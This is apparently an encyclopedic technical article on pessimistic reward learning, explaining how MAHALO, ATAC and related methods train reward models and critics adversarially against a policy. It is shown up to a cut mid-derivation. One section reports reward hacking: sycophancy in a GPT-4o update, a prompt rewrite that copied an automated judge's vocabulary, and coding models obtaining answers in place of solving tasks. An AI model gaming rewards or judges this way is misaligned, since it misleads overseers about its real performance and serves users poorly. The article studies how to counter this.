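# Pessimistic reward learning: training a reward model and a value critic together against the policy

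## Reward models, critics and how a policy exploits reward errors

Pessimistic reward learning is a family of methods in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by maximising a numerical reward. Often nobody can write down a formula for good behaviour, so developers fit a reward function to human labels, demonstrations or comparisons and train the system to score well on it. The fitted function has errors, and the system tends to learn to exploit them. Wherever the data leave the reward uncertain, a pessimistic method fits it to score the system lower during training. *MAHALO* (Li, Boots and Cheng, 2023) does this by training a reward model and a critic together against the system's current behaviour.

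### States, actions and long-run reward

Reinforcement learning treats a task as a sequence of steps. At each step the system observes a state $s$, takes an action $a$, receives a reward $r$ and moves to a next state $s'$, which the environment draws from a distribution $P(\cdot \mid s,a)$. For a walking robot, the state might be the joint angles and speeds, and the action might be the torque on each motor. A policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$. Li and colleagues define the reward on the transition between states, $R(s,s')$, so that they can use recordings that include states but not actions. Averaging $R(s,s')$ over the possible next states gives the reward of an action, $R(s,a)$.

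A policy's overall score is its expected discounted return,

$$J(\pi) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right], \qquad 0 \le \gamma < 1.$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ makes later rewards count for less and keeps the sum of rewards finite. A policy that collects a reward of 1 at every step scores $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$ and 100 when $\gamma = 0.99$. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026) call $1/(1-\gamma)$ the effective horizon because it reflects how far ahead rewards still matter.

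To improve a policy one needs to know which actions to change, and a single total does not show that. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ does: it is the expected discounted return from taking $a$ in $s$ and following $\pi$ from then on. It satisfies the Bellman equation,

$$Q^\pi(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[Q^\pi(s',\pi)\big],$$

where $\mathbb E$ averages over the next states $s'$ that the action can lead to, and $Q^\pi(s',\pi)$ is the average of $Q^\pi(s',a')$ over the actions $a'$ that $\pi$ would take in $s'$. The value of an action is its immediate reward plus the discounted value of wherever it leads. No other function satisfies the equation at every state and action.

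$R$ and $Q^\pi$ are unknown, so the learner replaces $R$ with a reward model $g$, which is learned from data and predicts how good an outcome is. It replaces $Q^\pi$ with a critic $f$, a learned estimate of long-run value. The Bellman error is the resulting difference between the two sides of the Bellman equation, $f(s,a) - g(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb{E}[f(s',\pi)]$.

Suppose a policy earns a true reward of 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, so its value is 10, but the critic outputs 12 everywhere. With the correct reward, the right-hand side of the Bellman equation is $1 + 0.9 \times 12 = 11.8$, so the Bellman error is only 0.2 although the value is off by 2. If the reward model instead outputs 1.2, the right-hand side becomes $1.2 + 10.8 = 12$ and the Bellman error is zero. The critic and the reward model are then consistent with each other but both wrong, and only a comparison with a real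 reward label would reveal the error. Reward errors also accumulate over time. In a state where the policy can stay indefinitely, an overestimate of 0.2 per step adds 2 to the predicted return at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 20 at $\gamma = 0.99$.

Much work on language models treats the problem as a single step. The prompt is the state, the complete response is the action, and the value of a response is its reward.

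### Learning from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning trains a policy on a fixed dataset of past transitions. It avoids trial and error, which makes a robot fall often and is not an option for a medical system. The policy that collected the data is called the behaviour policy, $\mu$, and the goal is usually to learn a policy that performs better than $\mu$.

How much better depends on coverage, meaning how well the data include the states and actions that a given policy would visit. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) expresses it as a ratio. Write $d^\pi(s,a)$ for the discounted share of its time that $\pi$ spends on the pair $(s,a)$, and $\mu(s,a)$ for that pair's share of the data. The coefficient $C^\pi$ is the smallest constant for which

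$$\frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)} \le C^\pi \quad \text{for every } s \text{ and } a.$$

If $\pi$ takes an action 10% of the time and that action makes up 1% of the data, $C^\pi$ is at least 10. If the data never contain the action, $C^\pi$ is infinite. An offline learner cannot collect the missing data. According to *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026), when the best policy visits states that the behaviour policy never reached, the data alone cannot support consistent improvement.

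Reward labels may cover even less than the transitions do. A laboratory may have long logs of a robot recorded for other purposes but only a few hours scored for the task at hand. Li and colleagues therefore keep two datasets, one of transitions with actions, $(s,a,s')$, and one of transitions with rewards, $(s,r,s')$, and do not assume they overlap.

Reward information comes in several forms. The simplest is a numerical label $r$ recorded for a transition, which the learner fits by choosing $g$ to make the squared difference $(g(s,s') - r)^2$ small. Demonstrations are recordings of an expert without numerical labels, so Li and colleagues give every expert transition the maximum reward. This is convenient, but nothing in the data marks any behaviour as bad, so a reward model that outputs the maximum for everything fits the demonstrations without error.

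Pairwise comparisons ask a judge which of two pieces of behaviour is better. The standard way to turn the answers into a reward is a model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. For two trajectory segments (short stretches of behaviour) $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$, McKinney, Krueger and colleagues (2023), in *On The Fragility of Learned Reward Functions*, write it as

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r\right)}{\exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} r\right) + \exp\left(\sum_{\sigma_2} r\right)},$$

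where each sum runs over the rewards in that segment. The learner chooses the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. Only the difference between the two sums matters. A difference of 0 means the judge is equally likely to pick either, a difference of 1 gives the better segment a 73% chance, and a difference of 2 gives it 88%. For language models the segments become two responses to one prompt, and adding a constant to every response's score changes nothing that the comparisons could detect.

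### How maximisation selects overestimates

Suppose five actions all have a true reward of 1.0, and a reward model estimates each with some error.

| Action | True reward | Error | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
| B | 1.0 | +0.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 1.0 | +0.4 | 1.4 |
| D | 1.0 | −0.2 | 0.8 |
| E | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |

The errors average exactly zero, so this reward model is unbiased by an ordinary test of accuracy. A policy that maximises the fitted reward takes C, which has a fitted reward of 1.4 and a true reward of 1.0. The error makes the predicted reward wrong but doesn't reduce the true reward the policy gets. If we add a sixth action, F, whose true and fitted rewards are both 1.2, the policy still takes C, and the error now leaves it with 0.2 less true reward than it would get from F.

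Economists and decision theorists encountered this effect long before machine learning researchers did. *Beating the Winner's Curse via Inference-Aware Policy Optimization* (2025) lists names for it, including the winner's curse and the optimizer's curse, and classifies it as a case of regression to the mean.

Searching over more candidates increases the expected overestimate. If the errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.3, the largest of 10 errors averages about 0.46, the largest of 100 about 0.75 and the largest of 1,000 about 0.97. In *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, Afrin and Shihab (2026) prove a general bound for a system that draws $K$ candidate responses and keeps the one with the highest score. Apart from any constant offset in the scores, the winner's expected overestimate is at most $\sqrt{2v\log K}$, where $v$ measures the spread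 of the errors. This bound grows slowly but without limit as $K$ increases.

Collecting more data helps only if the data cover the right actions. Chen and colleagues give an example with two actions, whose true rewards are 1 and 0. The dataset holds $N$ noisy observations, $N-1$ of the good action and one of the bad action. If the noise has standard deviation 1, the observation of the bad action exceeds 1 about 16% of the time, and a learner that picks the action with the higher average will then usually pick the bad one. The expected loss stays above 0.075 however large $N$ becomes. The dataset covers the best action almost perfectly, and the loss comes entirely from having so little data on the other action.

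Some reward errors do no damage. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, points out that a reward model which is wrong by the same constant everywhere still ranks every output correctly. Errors matter when they line up with the behaviour that training favours. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, study this for policy gradient, the usual way of training language models on a reward. An output whose fitted reward is below the policy's starting average generally gains no probability, so an error in that range is mostly harmless unless the output is the best one. Scoring a mediocre output too low can speed up learning by keeping the policy from settling on it. The classic harmful error is a high fitted reward on a bad output. Overestimates and underestimates therefore do unequal harm, which is some reason to prefer a reward model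 that errs low, although underrating the best behaviour is harmful too.

Reward exploitation means that a policy gains predicted reward through errors in the reward model while its true reward stalls or falls. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) lists the terms used for this and closely related failures, including reward hacking, reward gaming and overoptimization. Wahi gives a warning sign that can be checked during training, which is an update after which the expected fitted reward $\hat J$ has risen and the expected true reward $J$ has dropped. Checking for it requires a measure of $J$ that does not come from the reward model, and such measures are usually scarce. The check also misses the milder case in which $\hat J$ rises and $J$ stays the same.

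### Ignorance and bias

A reward model can overestimate the reward somewhere because of ignorance or bias. Ignorance means the data contain no labels there, or too few to determine the reward, so the estimate is whatever the fitted function happens to produce. Bias means the labels there are wrong and the model has learned them accurately.

McKinney and colleagues give a clear example of reward errors caused by missing data. Their environment has two rooms joined by a small doorway, and the true reward is for staying in the inside room. The policy that gathered the comparison data mostly stayed inside, so the reward model saw little of the other room and in places assigned spuriously high rewards there, which they call "reward delusions". The data-gathering policy still did well. But when they froze the reward model and trained new policies on it from scratch, some did better than the original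 policy and almost as many did much worse, with a true return near zero. Averaging five separately trained reward models removed the failures, because the five did not share the same delusions. McKinney and colleagues caution that remedies found in this toy environment may not carry over to larger ones.

The best-documented example of bias is sycophancy, the tendency of a language model to endorse a user's mistaken belief. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) took questions in which the user suggests or insists on a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30–40% of the prompts. When they sampled several responses per prompt and kept the highest-scoring one, sycophancy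 rose with the number of samples on those prompts and fell on the others. Their theory attributes the bias to the people who make the comparisons. It assumes unlimited comparison data, so more labels of the same kind would not remove the bias. Written principles are not guaranteed to remove it either. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), the language model Gemma gave preferences under the guidance of Claude's constitution, which explicitly discourages sycophancy, but a reward fitted to those preferences still put a positive weight on it.

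Comparing several reward models can expose errors caused by missing labels, but it may miss errors caused by bias. Where labels are missing, many different reward functions fit the data equally well, so disagreement between the trained models is a warning. *Helping or Herding?* (2023) found that reward models which agree on familiar data often disagree once training has moved the policy away from that data. It also found that a group of reward models can still be exploited when all its members make similar mistakes. Afrin and Shihab prove that no analysis of the scores alone can identify an error that every judge shares, and *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) shows that averaging more and more reward models with a common bias converges on the biased reward. A pessimistic method, which plans for the worst reward function that still fits the data, also relies on differences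 between reward functions, so it clearly helps where labels are missing, but it is doubtful that it helps against bias.

*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that came to give high scores to responses containing apologies. This would happen if the labellers really preferred apologies, but also if the training data had too few examples of bad answers containing apologies. The two causes can be hard to tell apart from the model's scores alone.

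### Exploitation in the systems of 2025 and 2026

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later because it flattered users and validated their doubts and anger. OpenAI's early assessment, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), was that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. One of these changes was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Offline tests had generally looked good, and the users who tried the update seemed to like it. The problem looks like bias in the labels, since the clicks were plentiful and sometimes favoured agreeable answers.

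Exploitation is less visible in robots trained on learned rewards. *CriticHack* (2026) reports robot policies whose task success rises under a learned visual reward while one kind of failure also increases, so a developer who watched only the success rate would see steady progress. Exploitation also does not require changing a model's parameters. Wahi describes a production system in which an automatic procedure rewrote a language model's instructions. One rewrite copied the vocabulary an automated judge preferred, which raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% without changing the system's precision in identifying defects.

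Coding models show a related problem without a learned reward. Their training commonly rewards programs for passing tests. In *Coding or Cheating?*, Gui (2026) found that nearly every frontier coding model he tested tried to get hold of the answer instead of working it out, mostly on the hardest tasks. A better-fitted reward model would not fix this, because the flaw is in what the tests and their environment allow.

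Developers usually train a reward model to fit labelled data, then train a policy to maximise the reward it predicts. Two reward functions that agree on the labelled data are equally accurate on it, even if they differ everywhere else, so a developer can choose between them on other grounds. Can the developer use this choice to get a reward model whose errors do not favour the policy?

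## Planning for the worst hypothesis that fits the data

One pessimistic method keeps every function that fits the data and scores each policy by the function that predicts the lowest return for it. An overestimate in one function then does not help a policy, because a function that predicts a lower return sets the score. Researchers first developed this method for critics, in problems where the data include every reward, and later extended it to learned rewards.

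### The version space and its lower bound

A hypothesis is a candidate for something the learner does not know, such as the reward function, the critic of a policy or the way the environment responds to actions. The version space $\mathcal H$ is the set of hypotheses that still fit the data, which in practice means those whose misfit stays below some threshold. Each hypothesis $h$ predicts a return $J_h(\pi)$ for a policy $\pi$. If the true hypothesis is in the set, then

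$$\min_{h \in \mathcal H} J_h(\pi) \le J(\pi),$$

because the true hypothesis predicts exactly $J(\pi)$, and the minimum over a set cannot exceed the value of any member.

The inequality holds for every policy at once, so a search through more policies cannot push the winner's score above its true return. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, derive a guarantee from it. Let $\hat\pi$ be the policy with the highest worst-case return, and compare it with any other policy $\pi$. The true return of $\hat\pi$ is at least its own worst case, which is at least the worst case of $\pi$. Therefore

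$$J(\pi) - J(\hat\pi) \le J(\pi) - \min_{h \in \mathcal H} J_h(\pi).$$

The loss relative to $\pi$ is at most the difference between $\pi$'s true value and its worst-case value. The data therefore need to cover only one good policy well.

Pessimism changes the choice only when the data determine some options better than others. In the earlier example with six actions, suppose each fitted reward could be off by up to 0.4. Subtracting 0.4 from all of them leaves action C ranked first, so the policy still doesn't choose F, whose true reward is higher. If the data had determined F's reward to within 0.1, F's worst case would be 1.1, above C's 1.0, and the policy would choose F.

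The inequality is guaranteed only if the set contains the true hypothesis. With a strict threshold, noise in the data may exclude it. A loose threshold keeps it but also admits hypotheses that underrate good policies. No threshold works well with biased labels, because collecting more of them strengthens the evidence against the true reward function.

### One worst case for the whole policy

A simpler form of pessimism lowers the value of each state-action pair separately. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* describes one such method, pessimistic value iteration, by Jin, Yang and Wang. The method computes values one step at a time and subtracts from each a penalty that grows with the uncertainty about that pair.

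Separate penalties can combine worst cases that cannot all be true at once. Suppose a policy passes through two states, and every reward function that fits the data gives a reward of $x$ in the first and $1-x$ in the second, for some unknown $x$ between 0 and 1. Without discounting, the policy's return is 1 for any $x$. Separate penalties would lower both rewards to 0 and predict a return of 0. But each hypothesis uses the same $x$ in both states, so the worst-case return over the version space is 1. This can also happen in a single step. If a language model divides its answers equally between two responses with rewards $x$ and $1-x$, its average reward is 0.5 for any $x$, but the two separate worst cases average 0.

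Xie, Cheng and colleagues (2021), in *Bellman-consistent Pessimism for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by applying pessimism only to the predicted return from the initial state, $s_0$. For each policy they collect the critics whose Bellman error on the dataset $\mathcal D$ is small, and they choose the policy whose lowest prediction is highest:

$$\hat\pi = \arg\max_{\pi} \min_{f \in \mathcal H_\pi} f(s_0,\pi).$$

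Here $\mathcal F$ is the class of critics the learner can represent, for example all the functions one neural network can compute. The version space $\mathcal H_\pi$ is the set of critics in $\mathcal F$ whose misfit $\mathcal E(f,\pi;\mathcal D)$ is below a threshold. Each policy has its own version space because each has its own Bellman equation.

Xie and colleagues measure the misfit $\mathcal E$ as the average squared difference between $f(s,a)$ and the recorded target $r + \gamma f(s',\pi)$, minus the smallest average squared difference that any function in $\mathcal F$ achieves against the same targets. Without the subtraction, the measure would penalise even the correct critic when the next state is random. Suppose an action gives no immediate reward and leads with equal probability to a state worth 0 or a state worth 10, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The correct value is 4.5 and the targets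 are 0 and 9, so the squared difference is 20.25 on every transition. After the subtraction, the correct critic's misfit is about zero.

Separate penalties need a reliable error estimate for each state and action, which Jiang and Xie describe as available for linear models but difficult to obtain for others. A version space doesn't need these estimates, but finding its worst critic is a hard optimisation problem, and doing so for every possible policy is infeasible.

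Xie and colleagues make the search manageable by replacing the limit on misfit with a penalty. Their algorithm, pessimistic soft policy iteration (PSPI), alternates between two steps. It first finds the critic that minimises

$$f(s_0,\pi) + \lambda\, \mathcal E(f,\pi;\mathcal D),$$

where the weight $\lambda$ sets the price of misfit. It then shifts the policy towards the actions that this critic rates highly, multiplying the probability of each action by $\exp(\eta f(s,a))$, with step size $\eta$, and rescaling. The final policy picks one of the intermediate policies at random at the start of each episode and follows it throughout.

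With unlimited data, the lower bound still holds after this change. The true critic $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error, so its total in the expression above is exactly $J(\pi)$. The minimising critic's total is no larger than that, and the penalty is never negative. Its predicted return is therefore at most $J(\pi)$ for any $\lambda \ge 0$, and the choice of $\lambda$ affects only how far below $J(\pi)$ the prediction falls. With finite data, the penalised version has a weaker guarantee than the constrained one.

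*Provable Benefits of Actor-Critic Methods for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zanette, Wainwright and Brunskill, 2021) obtains a similar bound for linear critics by shifting the fitted coefficients directly, which keeps the pessimistic critic linear. *OPRIDE* (2026) builds on Bellman-consistent pessimism for learning from preferences.

### Absolute and relative pessimism

The methods so far use absolute pessimism, which chooses the policy whose worst-case return is highest. Relative pessimism chooses the policy whose worst-case improvement over the behaviour policy $\mu$ is highest:

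$$\text{absolute: } \max_\pi \min_{h} J_h(\pi), \qquad \text{relative: } \max_\pi \min_{h} \big[J_h(\pi) - J_h(\mu)\big].$$

The two can disagree even in a tiny problem. Suppose there is a single decision between actions A and B, and the behaviour policy takes each half the time. The labels show that A's reward is 0.5. B has no labels, and its reward is some $b$ between 0 and 1.

| Policy | Return if B pays 0 | Return if B pays 1 | Worst return | Worst change from the behaviour policy |
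|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 | −0.25 |
| Half A, half B | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| Always B | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | −0.25 |

Let $p$ be the probability of taking A. The return is $0.5p + (1-p)b$, which is lowest at $b = 0$, where it equals $0.5p$. The best policy under absolute pessimism therefore has $p = 1$ and always takes A.

The behaviour policy returns $0.25 + 0.5b$, so the improvement over it is $(p - 0.5)(0.5 - b)$. If $p$ is above 0.5, the worst case is $b = 1$. For example, always taking A then earns 0.5, while the behaviour policy earns 0.75. If $p$ is below 0.5, the worst case is $b = 0$. Either way, the worst-case improvement is $-0.5\,|p - 0.5|$, which is negative unless $p = 0.5$, so relative pessimism keeps the half-and-half mix.

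If every $b$ between 0 and 1 were equally likely, all these policies would have the same expected return, 0.5. The two rules differ only in whether they guard against a low return or a loss compared with current practice. Relative pessimism predicts an improvement only when the new policy has a higher return than the old one under every remaining hypothesis. If the data showed that B's reward is at most 0.4, both rules would produce the policy that always takes A.

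Relative pessimism also preserves whatever the behaviour policy does. If that policy had taken A 90% of the time, the same calculation would give $p = 0.9$. Jiang and Xie discuss a different criterion, worst-case regret, which compares a policy with the best policy under each hypothesis. In this example, regret is $0.5p$ if B's reward is 1 and $0.5(1-p)$ if it is 0, so choosing A and B with equal probability minimises the worst-case regret, whatever the behaviour policy did.

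### The policy as leader and the critic as follower

Cheng, Xie and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially Trained Actor Critic for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, built an algorithm on relative pessimism and named it ATAC. They set it up as a Stackelberg game, a two-player game in which a leader moves first, knowing that the follower will respond optimally. The policy is the leader and the critic is the follower:

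$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathcal L_\mu(\pi, f^\pi), \qquad f^\pi \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F} \big[\beta\, \mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f) + \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)\big],$$

where

$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f) = \mathbb E_\mu\big[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)\big], \quad \mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f) = \mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(f(s,a) - R(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big].$$

The average $\mathbb E_\mu$ runs over the states and actions in the data. At each recorded state, $\mathcal L_\mu$ takes the critic's value for what $\pi$ would do and subtracts its value for the action $a$ that the behaviour policy took. The critic minimises this difference, while the Bellman penalty $\mathcal E_\mu$, with weight $\beta$, penalises the critic for departing from the recorded rewards and transitions. The policy then maximises the difference. Its objective leaves out the penalty, so the two objectives are not exact opposites.

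A standard identity, the performance difference lemma, connects $\mathcal L_\mu$ to actual returns:

$$(1-\gamma)\big(J(\pi) - J(\mu)\big) = \mathbb E_\mu\big[Q^\pi(s,\pi) - Q^\pi(s,a)\big].$$

Each term on the right is the gain from letting $\pi$ take over one step earlier. The states all come from the behaviour policy, so the learner can estimate the average without knowing where $\pi$ would go. The right-hand side is $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi, Q^\pi)$, and $Q^\pi$ has no Bellman error. If $\mathcal F$ contains $Q^\pi$, then

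$$\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,Q^\pi) \;\ge\; \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi) + \beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f^\pi) \;\ge\; \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi).$$

The first step holds because $f^\pi$ minimises the follower's objective, and the second because the penalty is never negative. The policy therefore maximises a lower bound on its true improvement, scaled by $1-\gamma$. When $\pi = \mu$, the two terms of $\mathcal L_\mu$ cancel on average for any critic, so copying the behaviour policy scores zero. If the learner can represent the behaviour policy, the best policy scores at least zero, so $J(\hat\pi) \ge J(\mu)$ for every $\beta \ge 0$. Cheng and colleagues call this robust policy improvement.

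Absolute pessimism has no comparable protection against a badly chosen weight, as the two-action example shows. ATAC assumes that every transition has a reward label; Li and colleagues add a learned reward to the follower, so an action such as B can be unlabelled. The critic assigns values $f_A$ and $f_B$ between 0 and 1, and only A's labels constrain it, through the penalty $\tfrac{\beta}{2}(f_A - 0.5)^2$. Under absolute pessimism the critic sets $f_B = 0$ and $f_A = 0.5 - p/\beta$, or zero if that is negative. The policy's score is then $p(0.5 - p/\beta)$, which is highest at $p = \beta/4$, or at $p = 1$ once $\beta$ reaches 4. With $\beta = 1$ the policy takes A only a quarter of the time. If B's true reward is zero, the policy's expected reward is 0.125, half that of the behaviour policy. With $\beta = 0$ every policy scores zero, so the method cannot rank them. Relative pessimism picks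 the half-and-half mix at every $\beta$.

Experiments support this. Cheng and colleagues tested ATAC on D4RL, a benchmark of simulated robot-control datasets on which an expert scores about 100. On one dataset for a hopping robot, ATAC beat the behaviour policy with $\beta$ from 0.01 to 10, while an absolute version did so only over a narrow range. With $\beta$ tuned separately for each version, ATAC scored 111.9 and the absolute version 46.5 on hopping data that mixed expert and mediocre behaviour. The absolute version did better on a few datasets, including one of mediocre hopping, where it scored 94.8 to ATAC's 85.6. Li and colleagues also found an absolute version of MAHALO more sensitive to its settings.

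The guarantee did not hold on datasets of human demonstrations, where ATAC performed worse than the behaviour policy however Cheng and colleagues tuned it, as did the other methods they compared. They suspect that people's actions depended on more than the current state, in which case no policy available to the learner could match them.

With neural networks, ATAC also only approximates the game. It updates both networks gradually rather than solving for the worst critic at each step, and it gives the critic a learning rate 1,000 times the policy's so that the critic roughly keeps up with the policy. Training was unstable when the critic's targets came only from a slowly updated copy of itself, a common technique in deep reinforcement learning. When the targets came only from the current critic, training was stable but produced poor policies, so Cheng and colleagues averaged the two losses.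 Jiang and Xie object that updating towards a frozen copy breaks the theory, because pessimism about the first step then does not easily change the values of later steps.

### Imitation when the rewards are unknown

Setting $\beta = 0$ removes the rewards and transitions from ATAC's objective, so the critic can be any function in $\mathcal F$. If $\pi$ takes some action less often than the behaviour policy $\mu$ does, a critic that gives a high value to that action and a low value to the rest makes $\pi$ look worse than $\mu$. If $\mathcal F$ is rich enough, it contains such a critic for every policy that differs from $\mu$, so the only policy that no critic scores below $\mu$ is $\mu$ itself.

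Cheng and colleagues conclude that imitation learning, which copies recorded behaviour without using rewards, is the most pessimistic form of offline reinforcement learning. The copying resembles the training of a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce imitations and another learns to tell them from real examples. This is harder to optimise than ordinary behaviour cloning, which fits the recorded actions. As $\beta$ rises from zero, the rewards rule out more critics, and the policy can depart from $\mu$ where all the remaining critics predict a gain. Cheng and colleagues suggest tuning a deployed system by starting $\beta$ at zero and raising it until performance drops.

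### Worst-case models of the environment

The hypothesis can also be a complete model of the environment that predicts the next state and the reward. Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022), in *RAMBO-RL*, apply absolute pessimism to such models. They train a model $\hat T$ to minimise

$$\lambda V^\pi_{\hat T} - \mathbb E_{\mathcal D}\big[\log \hat T(s',r \mid s,a)\big],$$

where $V^\pi_{\hat T}$ is the return that the model predicts for the current policy. The second term rewards accuracy on the recorded transitions. It has no direct effect where there are no data, and there the first term pushes the model towards outcomes that are bad for the policy. As in PSPI, a fixed weight stands in for a hard constraint, and Rigter and colleagues report that it needed little tuning.

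When they removed the adversarial term, the total score over 12 simulated locomotion datasets fell from 826 to 694, although the version without it did best on some individual datasets. They also observed that their method becomes pessimistic gradually, because the model starts as an ordinary fit and becomes less favourable as training proceeds. In a small test problem, this made the policy less likely to get stuck on a mediocre action than it was under a method that penalised values from the start.

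*Adversarial Model for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Bhardwaj, Xie and colleagues, 2023) uses relative pessimism instead. Its method, ARMOR, measures improvement against any reference policy the developer supplies, which need not be the one that collected the data. If the reference policy is available to the learner, copying it gives zero improvement under every model. The chosen policy is therefore never worse than the reference, as long as the true model is in the version space.

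A row of five cells illustrates this. The agent starts in the middle, and the reward is 0.1 in the leftmost cell and 1 in the rightmost. The data contain only moves to the left, while the reference policy always moves right. An offline method would typically learn to go left, the only behaviour the data support. But in some model that fits the data, the reference reaches a large reward on the right, and a policy that goes left does much worse than the reference. ARMOR therefore learns to follow the reference into the cells missing from the data, and receives the reward of 1.

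The result depends on the reference being good. If the rightmost cell gave no reward, the data would look the same, and ARMOR would still go right and give up the 0.1 that the data showed was available on the left.

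## Training the reward model and the critic together

ATAC needs a recorded reward for every transition, and those rewards limit how far its critic can underrate a policy. MAHALO uses the same game as ATAC but gives the follower two functions, a reward $g$ and a critic $f$. Training adjusts them together to fit the data and, within that constraint, to rate the policy as low as possible relative to the behaviour policy.

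### Two datasets that need not overlap

Li and colleagues call their problem offline policy learning from observations. The transition dataset holds triples $(s,a,s')$, which show how the environment responds to actions. A policy $\mu$ collects this dataset, and must do so in the environment where the learned policy will act. The reward dataset holds triples $(s,r,s')$ drawn from some distribution $\nu$. It can come from almost any source, as long as each $r$ is the true reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$, and it may include moves that the learner's robot can't make.

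Logs of a robot arm doing other jobs show how the arm moves, but their rewards are for the wrong task. A second robot with different motors may have been scored on the right task, but its motor commands don't work on the first robot. Because MAHALO defines reward on the move from $s$ to $s'$, the second robot's scores still apply. A label in the reward dataset for the move from $s$ to $s'$ also gives the reward for every action in the transition dataset that produced the same move.

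Several familiar problems are special cases:

| Problem | Reward dataset | Transition dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Offline reinforcement learning | Every recorded transition | The same transitions |
| Offline reinforcement learning with unlabelled data | Some of the recorded transitions | All of them |
| Imitation learning | Expert transitions, all given the maximum reward | The expert's transitions with actions, and optionally other recordings |
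| Imitation from observation | Expert states without actions, all given the maximum reward | Recordings of other policies |

The two datasets always leave a version space, the set of rewards and critics consistent with them. Li and colleagues give the example of a two-legged robot whose data show that falling earns nothing. Every remaining hypothesis gives a fall zero reward, but the hypotheses may differ on any behaviour the robot has not tried.

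### The objective

The policy is again the leader, and $f$ and $g$ together are the follower:

$$\hat\pi \in \arg\max_{\pi} \mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f^\pi),$$

$$(f^\pi,g^\pi) \in \arg\min_{f \in \mathcal F,\; g \in \mathcal G} \big[\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f) + \beta\,\mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f,g) + \alpha\,\mathcal E_\nu(g)\big].$$

The first term, $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f) = \mathbb E_\mu[f(s,\pi) - f(s,a)]$, is ATAC's comparison of the policy's actions with the recorded ones. The other two terms are

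$$\mathcal E_\nu(g) = \mathbb E_\nu\big[(g(s,s') - r)^2\big], \qquad \mathcal E_\mu(\pi,f,g) = \mathbb E_\mu\Big[\big(f(s,a) - g(s,a) - \gamma\,\mathbb E[f(s',\pi)]\big)^2\Big],$$

where $g(s,a)$ is the average of $g(s,s')$ over the next states that the action can lead to.

The term $\mathcal E_\nu$ is the ordinary error of a reward model on its labels, and the weight $\alpha$ sets how heavily that error is penalized. $\mathcal E_\mu$ is the Bellman error on the transition dataset, with weight $\beta$, and it uses the learned reward instead of the recorded reward used in ATAC. When $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are large, the follower has to fit both datasets closely and can be pessimistic only about what they don't determine. As in PSPI, the penalties replace hard limits on the errors.

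Fitting the reward model to the labels first, freezing it and then running ATAC on its predictions would be simpler, but it can fail badly with demonstrations, because a model that outputs the maximum reward everywhere fits them perfectly. Under that reward every behaviour is equally good, and the Bellman term keeps the critic consistent with it. Joint training lets $g$ fall on transitions that have no labels, so a policy that departs from the expert isn't rated highly just because a network extended the expert's reward to those transitions.

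### How pessimism passes from the critic to the reward

The term that makes the follower pessimistic, $\mathcal L_\mu(\pi,f)$, does not contain $g$. Minimising it lowers the critic's values for actions the policy takes more often than they appear in the data, and raises them for actions the policy takes less often. If $g$ appeared only in the label error, it would be an ordinary regression model, unaffected by the policy.

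The Bellman error links the critic $f$ to the reward model $g$. When the first term lowers $f(s,a)$ for some action, the critic's value falls below the reward plus the discounted value of the next state, and the Bellman penalty grows. The follower can reduce the penalty by raising $f$ again, which gives up some pessimism. It can also lower $g$, which keeps the pessimism and makes the lower value consistent with the reward model. Lowering $g$ is penalized only where there is a label, because it adds to the label error there. Li and colleagues stress this link because without it the reward could not change to let the critic be more pessimistic.

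### A worked example with one decision

In a simple example, a policy makes a single decision between actions A and B, with rewards between 0 and 1 and no later steps. Each action makes up half the data, and every recorded reward is 0.7. The current policy takes A 70% of the time and B 30%.

Because there is no next state, the follower can treat each action separately. Dividing an action's part of the objective by its share of the data leaves

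$$w f + \alpha (g - r)^2 + \beta (f - g)^2, \qquad w = \frac{\pi(a)}{\mu(a)} - 1.$$

The number $w$ says how much more often the policy takes the action than the data do. It is 0.4 for A, which the policy takes 40% more often, and −0.4 for B. At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to $f$ and $g$ are both zero:

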